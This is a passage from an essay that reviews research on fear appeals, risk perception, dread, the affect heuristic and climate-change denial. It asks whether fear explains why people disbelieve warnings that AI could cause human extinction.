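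One category of messages in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues had a negative average effect (−0.11 across 18 samples). These messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a tan or a bold driving style. The margin of error extended well above zero, so the true effect may be positive. Still, AI researchers who are proud of their work are in much the same position when someone tells them it could kill everyone, so it would be useful to know whether they react differently from the general public.

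Bigsby and Albarracín came closest to testing warnings without a remedy. In 17 comparisons, the message cast doubt on the recommended action, as the statement about condoms did. These messages still had a positive effect of 0.23. But a condom that sometimes fails still protects much better than no condom, and no health campaign tells people that they will probably die whatever they do.

### Accepting advice and believing in a threat

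Experiments on smoking usually measure whether people think smoking is foolish, intend to quit, or do quit. None of these is the same as believing that smoking is dangerous, since an addicted smoker can be certain that it causes cancer and keep smoking. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health, so participants seldom had reason to doubt that the threat existed. By contrast, Ruth's first question about extinction by AI is whether it could happen.

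Allen and Witte report that people rated a threat as more severe when a message described it as more severe, with a correlation of 0.44, the largest effect of any message feature on people's perceptions. People also saw themselves as more at risk when a message described them that way, with a correlation of 0.30. If people usually responded to alarming information by denying it, these correlations would be negative.

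People may still deny a danger in a milder way, by raising their estimate of it less than the evidence in a frightening message warrants. Allen and Witte describe a 1992 experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken that suggests this happens. People who read a message linking coffee to a disease were more critical of the alarming parts than of the reassuring parts, and the bias was greater among those whose own health was at stake. Only those readers had a strong reason to want the message to be false, so the experiment is better evidence of motivated reasoning than most research on fear appeals.

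Defensive readers may still follow the advice. According to a rival theory in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, defensive thinking helps frightening messages to persuade. A frightened person may criticise the warning but welcome the remedy, because she wants it to work. If so, a campaign can change her behaviour while she continues to downplay the danger, and experimenters who measure only behaviour would miss her denial.

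The experiments may have been too gentle to cause much denial. Ethics committees don't let researchers terrify people, and a talk on gum disease is much less frightening than one on human extinction. But *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* compared fear ratings from 80 sets of experimental messages with ratings from people who had faced real events such as wars and hurricanes, and found similar levels. The messages were probably still less frightening than those events, because people rate their fear relative to what they expect. Someone who gives a leaflet the top score would probably rate a hurricane higher if the scale allowed it.

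Participants also had to pay attention to the messages, but Allen and Witte point out that nobody knows whether television viewers would watch a frightening message or change the channel.

### Anger at the messenger

People often resist advice when they feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom, even if they had no objection to the advice itself. Researchers call this reactance and measure it by how angry people become and how many hostile thoughts they have about the message. In Witte's model, reactance is one of the three ways people manage fear, but they can feel it without being afraid.

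*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies on what provokes reactance. Controlling language, such as telling people what they must do, increased reactance, with a correlation of 0.20. Describing what people stood to lose rather than gain made no difference to reactance. Angrier people were less persuaded.

These results suggest that people resent orders more than bad news. If a campaigner tells Ruth that AI may kill everyone and that she must therefore support a ban, her irritation may come from being told what to support. Someone who angrily calls the scientist on the radio a fearmonger may be frightened, or he may just dislike being told what to think, so his anger is weak evidence that he is suppressing a fear of extinction.

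### A warning with nothing to do

Suppose the scientist on Ruth's radio says that AI may kill everyone within ten years and that listeners can do very little about it. Witte's model predicts that she will lose interest if she finds him unconvincing. If she finds him convincing, she perceives an extreme threat and almost no efficacy. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the model, describes how people who cannot reduce a risk distance themselves from it emotionally or deny it.

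The model only partly matches the fear explanation, because it does not predict whether Ruth will deny the danger, stop thinking about it or get angry with the scientist, and only denial would be disbelief. *The Day After* warned of nuclear war and offered almost no remedy, but its viewers did not come to think nuclear war less likely.

A warning that doesn't mention a remedy isn't necessarily hopeless. According to Allen and Witte, people who get no information about efficacy rely on their experience and existing beliefs. Ruth may remember that governments once agreed to stop most nuclear tests and assume they will do something similar about AI. A warning that says nobody can stop the threat would be a stricter test of how people respond to hopeless messages.

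Campaigners often try to solve the problem by giving people a small task, such as writing to a politician. Ruth knows she can write a letter but doubts it would make any difference. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they explained that the remedy was effective, but no better when they assured people of their ability to carry it out. If that holds for AI, campaigners should explain how a treaty or a safety law would prevent extinction instead of how easy the letter is to write. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* concludes nearly the opposite, that self-efficacy (people's belief that they can carry out the remedy) matters most. Researchers have rarely varied the two kinds of assurance separately, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

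Health research may also be a poor guide to threats that no individual can prevent. Sunscreen protects Ruth even if nobody else uses it, but her letter about AI achieves something only if many other people write too. Environmental problems often require many people to act as well, and Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for messages about them. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, so frightening messages on these subjects may change attitudes more than behavior.

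### A test of the model

Researchers could use a credible remedy to separate the effect of fear on people's beliefs from the effect of evidence. They could give two groups an article about the danger from AI with the same arguments and frightening details, but end one version by stating that nobody can prevent extinction and the other with a plausible account of how governments could. They would then ask both groups how likely extinction would be if nobody acted. The question specifies that nobody acts because people who had read about a remedy might otherwise sensibly give a lower estimate, since a remedy that works makes extinction less likely.

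Suppose two groups read articles with the same evidence that AI could cause human extinction, but only one group's article ends with a remedy. If that group put the risk at 15 percent on average and the other put it at 5 percent, the hopeless ending would seem to have made people deny the danger. The gap should also be widest among people whom the article frightened, because those who found it absurd had no fear to control. If both groups said 15 percent, that would count against the fear explanation. If the remedy made people more willing to write letters but left their estimates unchanged, hopelessness would explain why people do nothing about AI, but not why they disbelieve in the danger.

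If people believed a scientist who proposes a solution more than one who offers only doom, that would not necessarily show motivated disbelief, because the first scientist may simply sound more sensible. People could also find the second scientist more convincing if they take an expert's despair as a sign that the danger is very great. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have tested dire messages about climate change, and other researchers have shown people fearful and hopeful articles about AI.

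Defenders of the model can also easily explain away unwelcome results. If the hopeless article persuades people, they can say that readers thought of a remedy themselves, and if it has no effect, that readers may never have felt threatened. To prevent this, researchers should measure fear, perceived threat and efficacy as soon as people have read the evidence, before they reach the ending. By the end of the article, someone who has talked herself out of the danger will rate it as low, just like someone who never believed in it.

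## How fear raises perceived risk: dread and the affect heuristic

Psychologists who study risk perception have mostly found that a hazard seems riskier to people when they dread it, and that frightened people give higher estimates of risk than calm or angry ones. Wishful thinking has the opposite effect, making a frightened person lower her estimate. The research began in the 1970s, when nuclear power worried the public far more than it worried experts.

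### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly. For their 1978 paper *How safe is safe enough?*, 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, judged 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, handguns and nuclear power. They also rated each one on nine scales, such as how much people can control the risk and how much they dread it.

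In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Hazards that people rated as uncontrollable usually also scored high for killing many people at once, so one combined score can largely replace those two scales. Factor analysis, a statistical method, reduces the ratings to a few combined scores that preserve most of the information. In the 2013 data, two such scores, unfamiliarity and dread, accounted for 84 percent of the variation.

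The table shows the average ratings of two hazards. It also shows how closely each scale follows each combined score, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect opposite.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power | Match with unfamiliarity | Match with dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediate to delayed | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
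| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 4.4 | 2.2 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| New to old | 5.7 | 3.7 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Calm to dread | 2.6 | 5.3 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

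In a 1987 *Science* article, Slovic mapped 81 hazards in the same way. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity mattered less. In the 2013 data, unfamiliar hazards seemed slightly less risky than familiar ones with the same dread score.

The two dimensions are less clearly separate than textbooks suggest. In the 1978 data, the scale for gut-level dread correlated about equally with both. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk. They found one strong dimension, resembling dread, that correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, but did not fully recover the second. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that the nine scales also did not always sort into dread and unfamiliarity for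 COVID-19 and mpox.

Dread therefore predicts perceived risk well, but these results are averages for each hazard. People rate nuclear power as both more dreadful and riskier than bicycles, yet the people who dread it most may not be the ones who think it riskiest. The averages also don't show that dread causes the higher risk ratings, because a hazard that can kill thousands at once gives people a reason for both ratings.

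### Was the public wrong about nuclear power?

League members and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, which might suggest that dread had led the other groups to exaggerate the risk.

But when Slovic and his colleagues asked the League members and students how many people each of the 30 hazards killed in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure. For an especially disastrous year, many people imagined tens of thousands of deaths from nuclear power. They thought it was risky because of an accident that had not happened and so was not included in counts of past deaths.

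Critics of the expert view argue that the public was also weighing other real features of the risk. A family living near a reactor may have had no say in the matter, unlike a skier who chooses the slope. An accident can make a region uninhabitable, and the waste will outlast anyone who benefited from the electricity. Thinking these things matter is not an error of fact. Slovic largely agreed, and concluded that the public's attitudes contained wisdom as well as mistakes.

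Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an attempt to isolate the effect of dread. Researchers asked people to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve emissions. They told everyone about each technology's emissions and health risks, but showed only some people the technologies' names. The researchers estimated that dread led people to choose 40 percent less nuclear power than they otherwise would have. But the word "nuclear" reminds people of waste and weapons, so some of that 40 percent may reflect concerns that the information provided didn't cover.

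Extinction by AI is an extreme case of the same problem. It has killed nobody so far, so we can learn nothing useful about it from past deaths, and it would be involuntary for almost everyone. Ruth can reasonably want governments to spend more on preventing it than on preventing an equal number of expected road deaths. But the horror of extinction is no reason to think it more likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* notes that people dread nuclear war while thinking it relatively improbable. People who give a hazard a high "risk" rating may therefore mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or both.

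### The affect heuristic

In psychology, "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. According to the affect heuristic, people judge how risky something is by that feeling, which is quicker than weighing evidence. Someone who likes mobile phones will tend to think them both useful and safe, while someone who dislikes pesticides will tend to think them both dangerous and useless. In reality, riskier things probably tend to be more beneficial, because people would ban or abandon anything very dangerous and of little use.

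Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether people rely more on feelings when they have little time to analyze. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars and chemical plants, and gave half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. If hurried students rely more on feelings, their ratings should show a stronger inverse link between risk and benefit. The average correlation within a person's ratings was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. For alcohol, hurried students who saw more benefit tended to see much less risk (−0.71), while the other students' ratings of risk and benefit were almost unrelated (0.07).

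In a second experiment, 213 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each that covered either its risks or its benefits, but not both, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the passage had not mentioned any. In 10 of 12 such comparisons, the rating that the passage did not address moved in the predicted direction.

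The results for individuals were weaker. Only half of the passages changed a reader's rating of risk or benefit in the intended direction. When one did, the reader's rating of the other moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and moved the opposite way 23 percent. Finucane and colleagues also could not rule out that readers were reasoning from the passages instead of relying on feeling. A student who reads that federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant might infer that the plants must be worth the trouble. Emir Efendić, Gilad Feldman and others repeated the second experiment with larger samples in 2022 and again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, but reading about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier.

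The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit seems to depend on whether the same people rate both. The 1978 study found little systematic relationship, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. In both studies, one group judged the risks and another judged the benefits. Finucane and colleagues had each student judge both, so a student's liking for a technology could influence both answers.

The affect heuristic also offers an explanation for disbelief in extinction by AI that doesn't involve fear. An engineer who loves her work may think AI is safe because she likes it, and her disbelief would be hard to distinguish from that of a colleague who is secretly terrified. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public about what AI might do. People who saw more benefit in AI tended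 to see less risk in it, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was only −0.30 among 119 academic AI experts, who seem to have better separated their judgments of risk and benefit.

### Why a small chance can feel like a large one

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* distinguishes "risk as feelings", our fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. In an influential earlier review, "Risk as Feelings" (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two colleagues argued that the two often conflict because they respond to different things. Analysis depends on how likely and how bad an outcome is, while feelings depend more on how vividly a person can picture it, how soon it will come and whether she has been through anything like it.

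Feelings respond only weakly to probability. Loewenstein and his colleagues described experiments in which volunteers waited for a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a more painful shock, but the chance of receiving one made little difference unless it was zero. In a separate study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance was 1 percent and $10 if it was 99 percent. Students would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

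This is a problem for the fear explanation. In the model by Engelmann and colleagues, halving Ruth's estimate halves her anxiety. But if a 1 percent chance of extinction feels almost as bad as a 10 percent chance, lowering her estimate from 10 to 1 percent gives her little relief. Only complete denial would reduce her anxiety much. Fear might then explain why someone insists that extinction can't happen, but it wouldn't explain well why many people give a low estimate above zero.

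### Fear and anger

A bad mood can make unrelated dangers seem more common. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a newspaper-style account of a death and then asked them how many people died each year from various causes. Reading the account raised their estimates for many causes, including ones unrelated to the story.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought that different negative emotions affect judgments of risk differently. People feel fear when they are uncertain and lack control, and anger when they are sure who is to blame and feel able to do something about it. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these attitudes into their next judgment, so fear makes them pessimistic and anger makes them optimistic. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Replicating the relationship between emotions and judgments of risk* gives the example of someone who becomes afraid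 of nuclear war and then grows more pessimistic about risks unrelated to war.

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) reported four studies. In the first three, people with fearful temperaments preferred safe options and thought good events less likely and bad events more likely to happen to them, while people with angry temperaments resembled happy people. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner made participants afraid or angry and found the same contrast.

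About two months after the September 11 attacks, Lerner and three colleagues tested how fear of a real threat affects perceived risk, in an online experiment with a representative sample of 973 Americans. Some participants wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks and saw a frightening picture and news report. Others wrote about what angered them most and saw a picture and report chosen to provoke anger. The frightened group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group and planned more precautions. People who were already more fearful before the experiment also gave higher estimates. On average, participants thought they had about a one-in-five chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, which turned out to be far too high.

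The experiment is especially relevant to the fear explanation because the researchers made people more afraid of terrorism and then asked how likely it was. If people deny a danger when it frightens them, the frightened group should have given lower estimates than the angry group, but it gave higher ones. Anger may have caused part of the gap by making the other group more optimistic, but that would not be denial caused by fear either. Fischhoff, Lerner and two colleagues found the same difference a year later, even when they asked people to judge how great the risk had been over the previous year.

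Later evidence for Lerner and Keltner's theory is less clear. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three studies of temperament with 780 Americans. Their results supported the theory for general optimism about the future and for good and ambiguous events, but not for bad events or willingness to take risks. This conclusion covers the predictions for fear, anger and happiness together, so fear may still have affected how people judged bad events. But because extinction is a bad event, the original finding is less secure when applied to it.

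Lu and colleagues note that some of the original results were only marginally significant and that one study compared only people with extreme scores. They left the experiment that induced fear and anger for later research. Chambers (2024) oversaw the review of the replication and approved it in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework in explaining links between emotion*. In the wider literature, fear also tends to make people take fewer risks, although some experiments find no effect. But people may be more cautious because they care more about the harm, without thinking it more likely.

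In the debate over AI, anger at a scientist for spreading panic may itself lower a person's estimate of the risk. Angry opponents of the AI companies may also be more confident than frightened ones that governments can stop the companies.

### The roads after September 11

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated how many people died because they were afraid to fly after the September 11 attacks. He reasoned that people avoid dread risks, which he defined as unlikely events that kill many people at once. In the last three months of 2001, Americans flew less and drove more, particularly on the rural interstate highways used for long journeys. Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in those months with those in the previous five years and estimated that about 350 extra people died on the roads, more than had died aboard the four hijacked planes. He later estimated that about 1,500 extra people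 died on the roads in the first twelve months after the attacks.

Garrick Blalock and two other economists also found extra road deaths, and estimated that as many as 2,300 may have resulted from the attacks. But people had reasons besides fear to drive short trips instead of flying, since new security checks had made flying slower and more tiresome.

Jenny Su and colleagues challenged Gigerenzer's explanation in 2009. They found that the increase in road deaths was concentrated in the north-eastern states, nearest to the attacks, where more fatal crashes also involved alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress was making people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that deaths had increased most in regions where people drove more, and that people drove more where there were more highways and cars. Living close to New York also made a difference, but a smaller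 one.

Alejandro López-Rousseau did not find the same pattern in Spain. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, people took the train less but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise.

The American evidence suggests that dread can make people take harmful precautions. It is weaker evidence that dread changes what they believe, because these researchers counted journeys and deaths but didn't ask travellers how likely they thought another hijacking was. A man who drives from Chicago to Denver may know that flying is safer but not want to spend three hours frightened in a plane.

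### Where AI fits

Judged by the features in the 1978 study, extinction by AI looks like an even more extreme version of nuclear power. It would kill everyone, nobody would have much control over it, and the threat is new and poorly understood. It should therefore score very high on dread.

But only one of the nine scales asks about feelings. A hazard can score high on the dread dimension because people consider it fatal, catastrophic and uncontrollable, even if they think about it calmly. Ruth could give extinction by AI sevens on those scales without feeling upset.

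According to Finucane and colleagues, feelings influence judgment through the images they are attached to. People who remember Chernobyl can picture a burning reactor and evacuated towns, but nobody remembers a human extinction. Most available images of AI causing one come from films, which people know are fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the usual accounts of extinction contain little that people can connect with their own lives. A story about a daughter who can't find work because of AI gives readers a specific person to worry about, unlike a warning about "humanity".

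The survey by Brauner and colleagues, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), fits this account. On a scale from −100 to 100, the German public rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity at 42, against an average of 35 for all 71 scenarios. They rated criminals' use of AI, a much smaller harm, at 68. People may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, because it stirred little emotion, or both. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, reports that in experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants were more concerned about harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity.

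*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoids part of this ambiguity by asking about likelihood and impact separately for 18 large-scale risks. American voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. Voters who expected misuse of AI also tended to expect political and economic harm, and those who expected such harm tended to expect catastrophe. Experts treated these dangers as more independent. Voters may have judged all these risks by a general unease about AI, as the affect heuristic predicts. They may also have reasoned that a country in political turmoil would be worse at preventing a catastrophe.

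If Wiggins is right that extinction by AI stirs little emotion, fear cannot explain most people's disbelief. Most of this research suggests that frightened people tend to give higher estimates of risk, but fear would have to lower their estimates to explain disbelief. Critics of the warnings use the same research to argue that dread has misled the people who worry about AI.

The shock experiments by Engelmann and colleagues remain an exception. The Americans in Lerner's study had vivid evidence of danger from watching the attacks on television, and their fear could prompt them to take precautions. People waiting for a shock had no such evidence and no precautions to take. Ruth's position is closer to theirs, though she is judging a real-world danger, as the Americans were. Fear could cause her disbelief only if it lowered her estimate of the risk more than it raised it.

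## Climate change denial: fear compared with ideology and identity

Researchers have studied disbelief in climate change more closely than disbelief in any other global threat. Some attribute it to fear, and others to party loyalty, faith in free markets, distrust of scientists or dislike of the policies that would follow. Mistakes about climate change are easier to identify than mistakes about extinction by AI, because nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet.

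Outright denial is a minority view. *Gender differences in climate change denial in Sweden* reports that across 21 countries, 9 to 31 percent of people believe human-caused climate change is a hoax. Others accept that the climate is changing but deny that people are the cause or that the change will do much harm.

### The case for fear

Some papers still attribute climate denial to fear. *The dynamics of loss and hope in a world of wars* compares the climate to a womb or a mother's lap, and argues that people naturally want to deny signs that something so basic to their security is failing. *The political psychology of climate denial* (2026) lists existential anxiety among six causes of denial. It also lists psychological distance, the sense that a danger is remote, which is unlikely to explain denial in someone who is terrified.

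People often cite two experiments in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) as evidence that frightening messages cause denial. Feinberg and Willer assumed that many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that will ruin the lives of blameless children contradicts that belief, and Feinberg and Willer proposed that people protect the belief by denying the catastrophe.

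In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice". They then read an article that began with data from the United Nations' climate panel. One version ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the hopeful ending reduced skepticism about climate change and the apocalyptic one increased it. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

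The design resembles the test with hopeful and hopeless articles about AI and has the same weakness, which is that readers may simply trust the hopeful writer more.

The second experiment had only 45 participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched alarming videos about global warming, and the group that had unscrambled the reassuring sentences was more skeptical afterward. Since both groups saw the videos, the experiment can't show whether the videos themselves made anyone more skeptical. With about 22 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.85 standard deviations.

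Feinberg and Willer later joined two colleagues in questioning these results. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered, noted that public opinion had changed since, and proposed replications with 6,860 people in total.

Even if the original results are right, they don't quite support the fear explanation. In Feinberg and Willer's account, people deny climate change because it conflicts with their belief that the world is fair. Ruth could be terrified of AI without ever having held that belief, or she could find the idea of extinction deeply unjust and not be afraid of it.

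An effect in the opposite direction also failed to replicate. A 2018 study found that a threatening message about the climate made young adults think the risk was greater. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and did not find that effect. One short message, frightening or not, may do little to change people's estimate of a threat they have heard about for years.

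### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One exercise described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style to arouse negative emotions. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate they found four statements, such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity". They also rated climate policies, said whether they would share climate information on social media, and could do a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees.

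None of the eleven exercises lowered average belief in climate change, and several did almost nothing. The most effective one, which made climate change feel closer in time and place, raised belief by 2.3 points. If people deny dangers out of fear, that exercise should have lowered belief.

The doom-and-gloom message increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other exercise, and the increase occurred even among skeptics. But it reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. It also seemed to reduce the number of trees people worked to have planted.

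Some of these people may have been resisting the message, but they resisted the policies more clearly than the facts. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may simply have been running out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that vivid accounts of the damage could have made planting a few trees seem futile.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of the fear explanation. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. The upsetting message also contained information about climate change that should have raised belief, so a small amount of fear-driven denial could have cancelled out the increase. But several exercises that were not designed to frighten anyone also hardly changed belief, so there is no particular reason to think this happened.

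A second large experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways of getting people to campaign and donate, with 31,324 American participants. The Stanford Daily reported the study under the headline *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Campaigners who want people to act may therefore have good reason to avoid gloomy messages.

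### A warm winter in Norway

For her book *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000 to 2001 in a rural Norwegian town, where she found plenty of dread about global warming but very little disbelief in it. The snow came late that winter, and the ski area opened on artificial snow. People knew about global warming and mentioned it when they talked about the strange weather, but they seldom discussed it as a political problem, and the town went on much as before.

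In interviews, residents told Norgaard that they feared for the future, felt guilty about living so comfortably in a country that exports oil, and didn't know what they could do. She argued that they collectively kept these feelings at a distance by following unspoken rules about what to discuss and how much emotion to show. A teacher, for example, might feel she had to stay hopeful in front of her pupils. Norgaard called this "socially organized denial." She used the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term "implicatory denial" for accepting a fact but not its moral or political implications.

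Norgaard's fieldwork is good evidence that dread and guilt can keep a whole community quiet about something it knows to be true, without changing anyone's mind about the facts. If Ruth's colleagues never mention AI in the staff room, they may be following a similar unspoken rule against raising the subject.

### What predicts disbelief

Surveys are better suited to finding out who denies climate change. Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. They calculated how strongly belief in climate change correlated with 27 other variables, including these:

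| Variable | Correlation with belief in climate change |
|---|---|
| Seeing nature as fragile and in need of protection | 0.49 |
| Trust in scientists | 0.37 |
| Thinking that scientists agree | 0.35 |
| Supporting a left-wing party | 0.30 |
| Knowing facts about the climate | 0.25 |
| Describing oneself as left-wing | 0.15 |
| Education | 0.12 |
| Having lived through extreme weather | 0.05 |
| Preferring a hierarchical society | −0.26 |
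| Individualistic values | −0.28 |
| Faith in free markets | −0.30 |

Values and politics predicted belief in climate change much better than education or experience of extreme weather did. They still left most of the variation between people unexplained, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9 percent of it.

None of the 27 variables measures fear. Hornsey and colleagues left out perceived risk, and people's sense of whether they could reduce it, because many questions about these assume that the person already believes in climate change. That was sensible, but the largest review of climate belief therefore cannot be used to rank fear against ideology. The low figure for extreme weather is indirect evidence about fear. People who have been through a flood or a heatwave were presumably frightened, and they are very slightly more likely, not less, to believe in climate change.

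Hornsey and colleagues concluded that party matters more than general political outlook because its correlation with belief in climate change was twice as large. But their party figures came from American and Australian polls, while the figures for political outlook also drew on a survey of 32 countries. Differences between countries may therefore explain part of the gap.

In *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations*, Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) found that the link between conservative ideology and climate skepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the 24 other countries they studied. Conservatives seem to reject climate science most where politics has made it a partisan issue, rather than equally everywhere.

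Dread of climate change does not easily explain this pattern. Conservatives and liberals in Texas face the same heat, and nobody has shown that the conservatives find it more terrifying. If conservatives denied climate change because they are more sensitive to threats in general, conservatives in other countries should deny it about as readily as American ones.

### Motives other than dread

People can have a motive to disbelieve in a catastrophe without being afraid of it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argued that one such motive is to protect one's standing in a group, and they call reasoning driven by this motive identity-protective. An ordinary person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she can lose the respect of her friends and neighbours if she disagrees with them about it. She therefore has an incentive to believe what they believe.

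In 2012, Kahan and his colleagues tested this explanation against the simpler idea that skeptics don't understand the science. They measured the scientific literacy and numeracy of 1,540 American adults and asked how serious a risk climate change was. If ignorance were the problem, people who knew more science should have worried more and agreed more with each other. Instead, the most scientifically literate people were the most divided. Those with egalitarian and communal values saw a slightly greater risk the more science they knew, while those with hierarchical and individualistic values saw less. The researchers concluded that people use their knowledge to defend their side's position.

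Another proposed motive is to defend society as it is. Psychologists use the term "system justification" for the tendency to see the existing system as fair and legitimate. As the replication study *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* explains, Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith proposed in 2010 that people with this tendency deny environmental problems because admitting them means admitting that the system is at fault. They reported that the effect disappeared when they described environmental protection as patriotic and a way to preserve the American way of life. The replication found limited and mixed evidence that this framing works.

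In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay described a third motive, solution aversion. They suspected that many Republicans disbelieve in climate change because they dislike the proposed solutions. In one experiment, participants read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22 percent agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. In another experiment, people with liberal views on guns played down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun control.

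Both versions of the climate text presented the same science and the same danger, but the Republicans in the study were less willing to believe in the danger when the proposed remedy was regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they were rejecting a frightening prospect. It also complicates the theory of fear appeals, in which offering a remedy helps people to accept a threat. A remedy may only help if the audience finds it tolerable.

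### The same evidence, different conclusions

Two people can disagree more after seeing the same warning, even if neither wants a particular answer to be true. Suppose two neighbours both think there is a 50 percent chance that climate change will be serious, and that if it will be, scientists are 90 percent likely to warn about it. They differ only on how likely scientists are to warn about it if it won't be serious. The first puts that chance at 10 percent. The second thinks scientists get grants by sounding alarmed, and puts it at 80 percent.

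When the warning comes, each of them should update by the ordinary rule of probability:

- first neighbour: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent
- second neighbour: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = about 53 percent

The two neighbours now differ by 37 points, though neither has engaged in motivated reasoning. The second may be wrong about scientists, but that is a mistake about whom to trust. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that differences in whom people trust explain much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about the climate just as well.

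Kahan's result is also consistent with people relying on their prior beliefs and trusted sources, since those who know more science may have stronger prior views and know better what their trusted sources think. In 2023 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook measured people's prior beliefs about climate change, then asked them to judge arguments about it. Some did so under time pressure and with a distracting task, which limited how much they could think. Thinking more brought people's judgments closer to their prior beliefs, but it did not increase the influence of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

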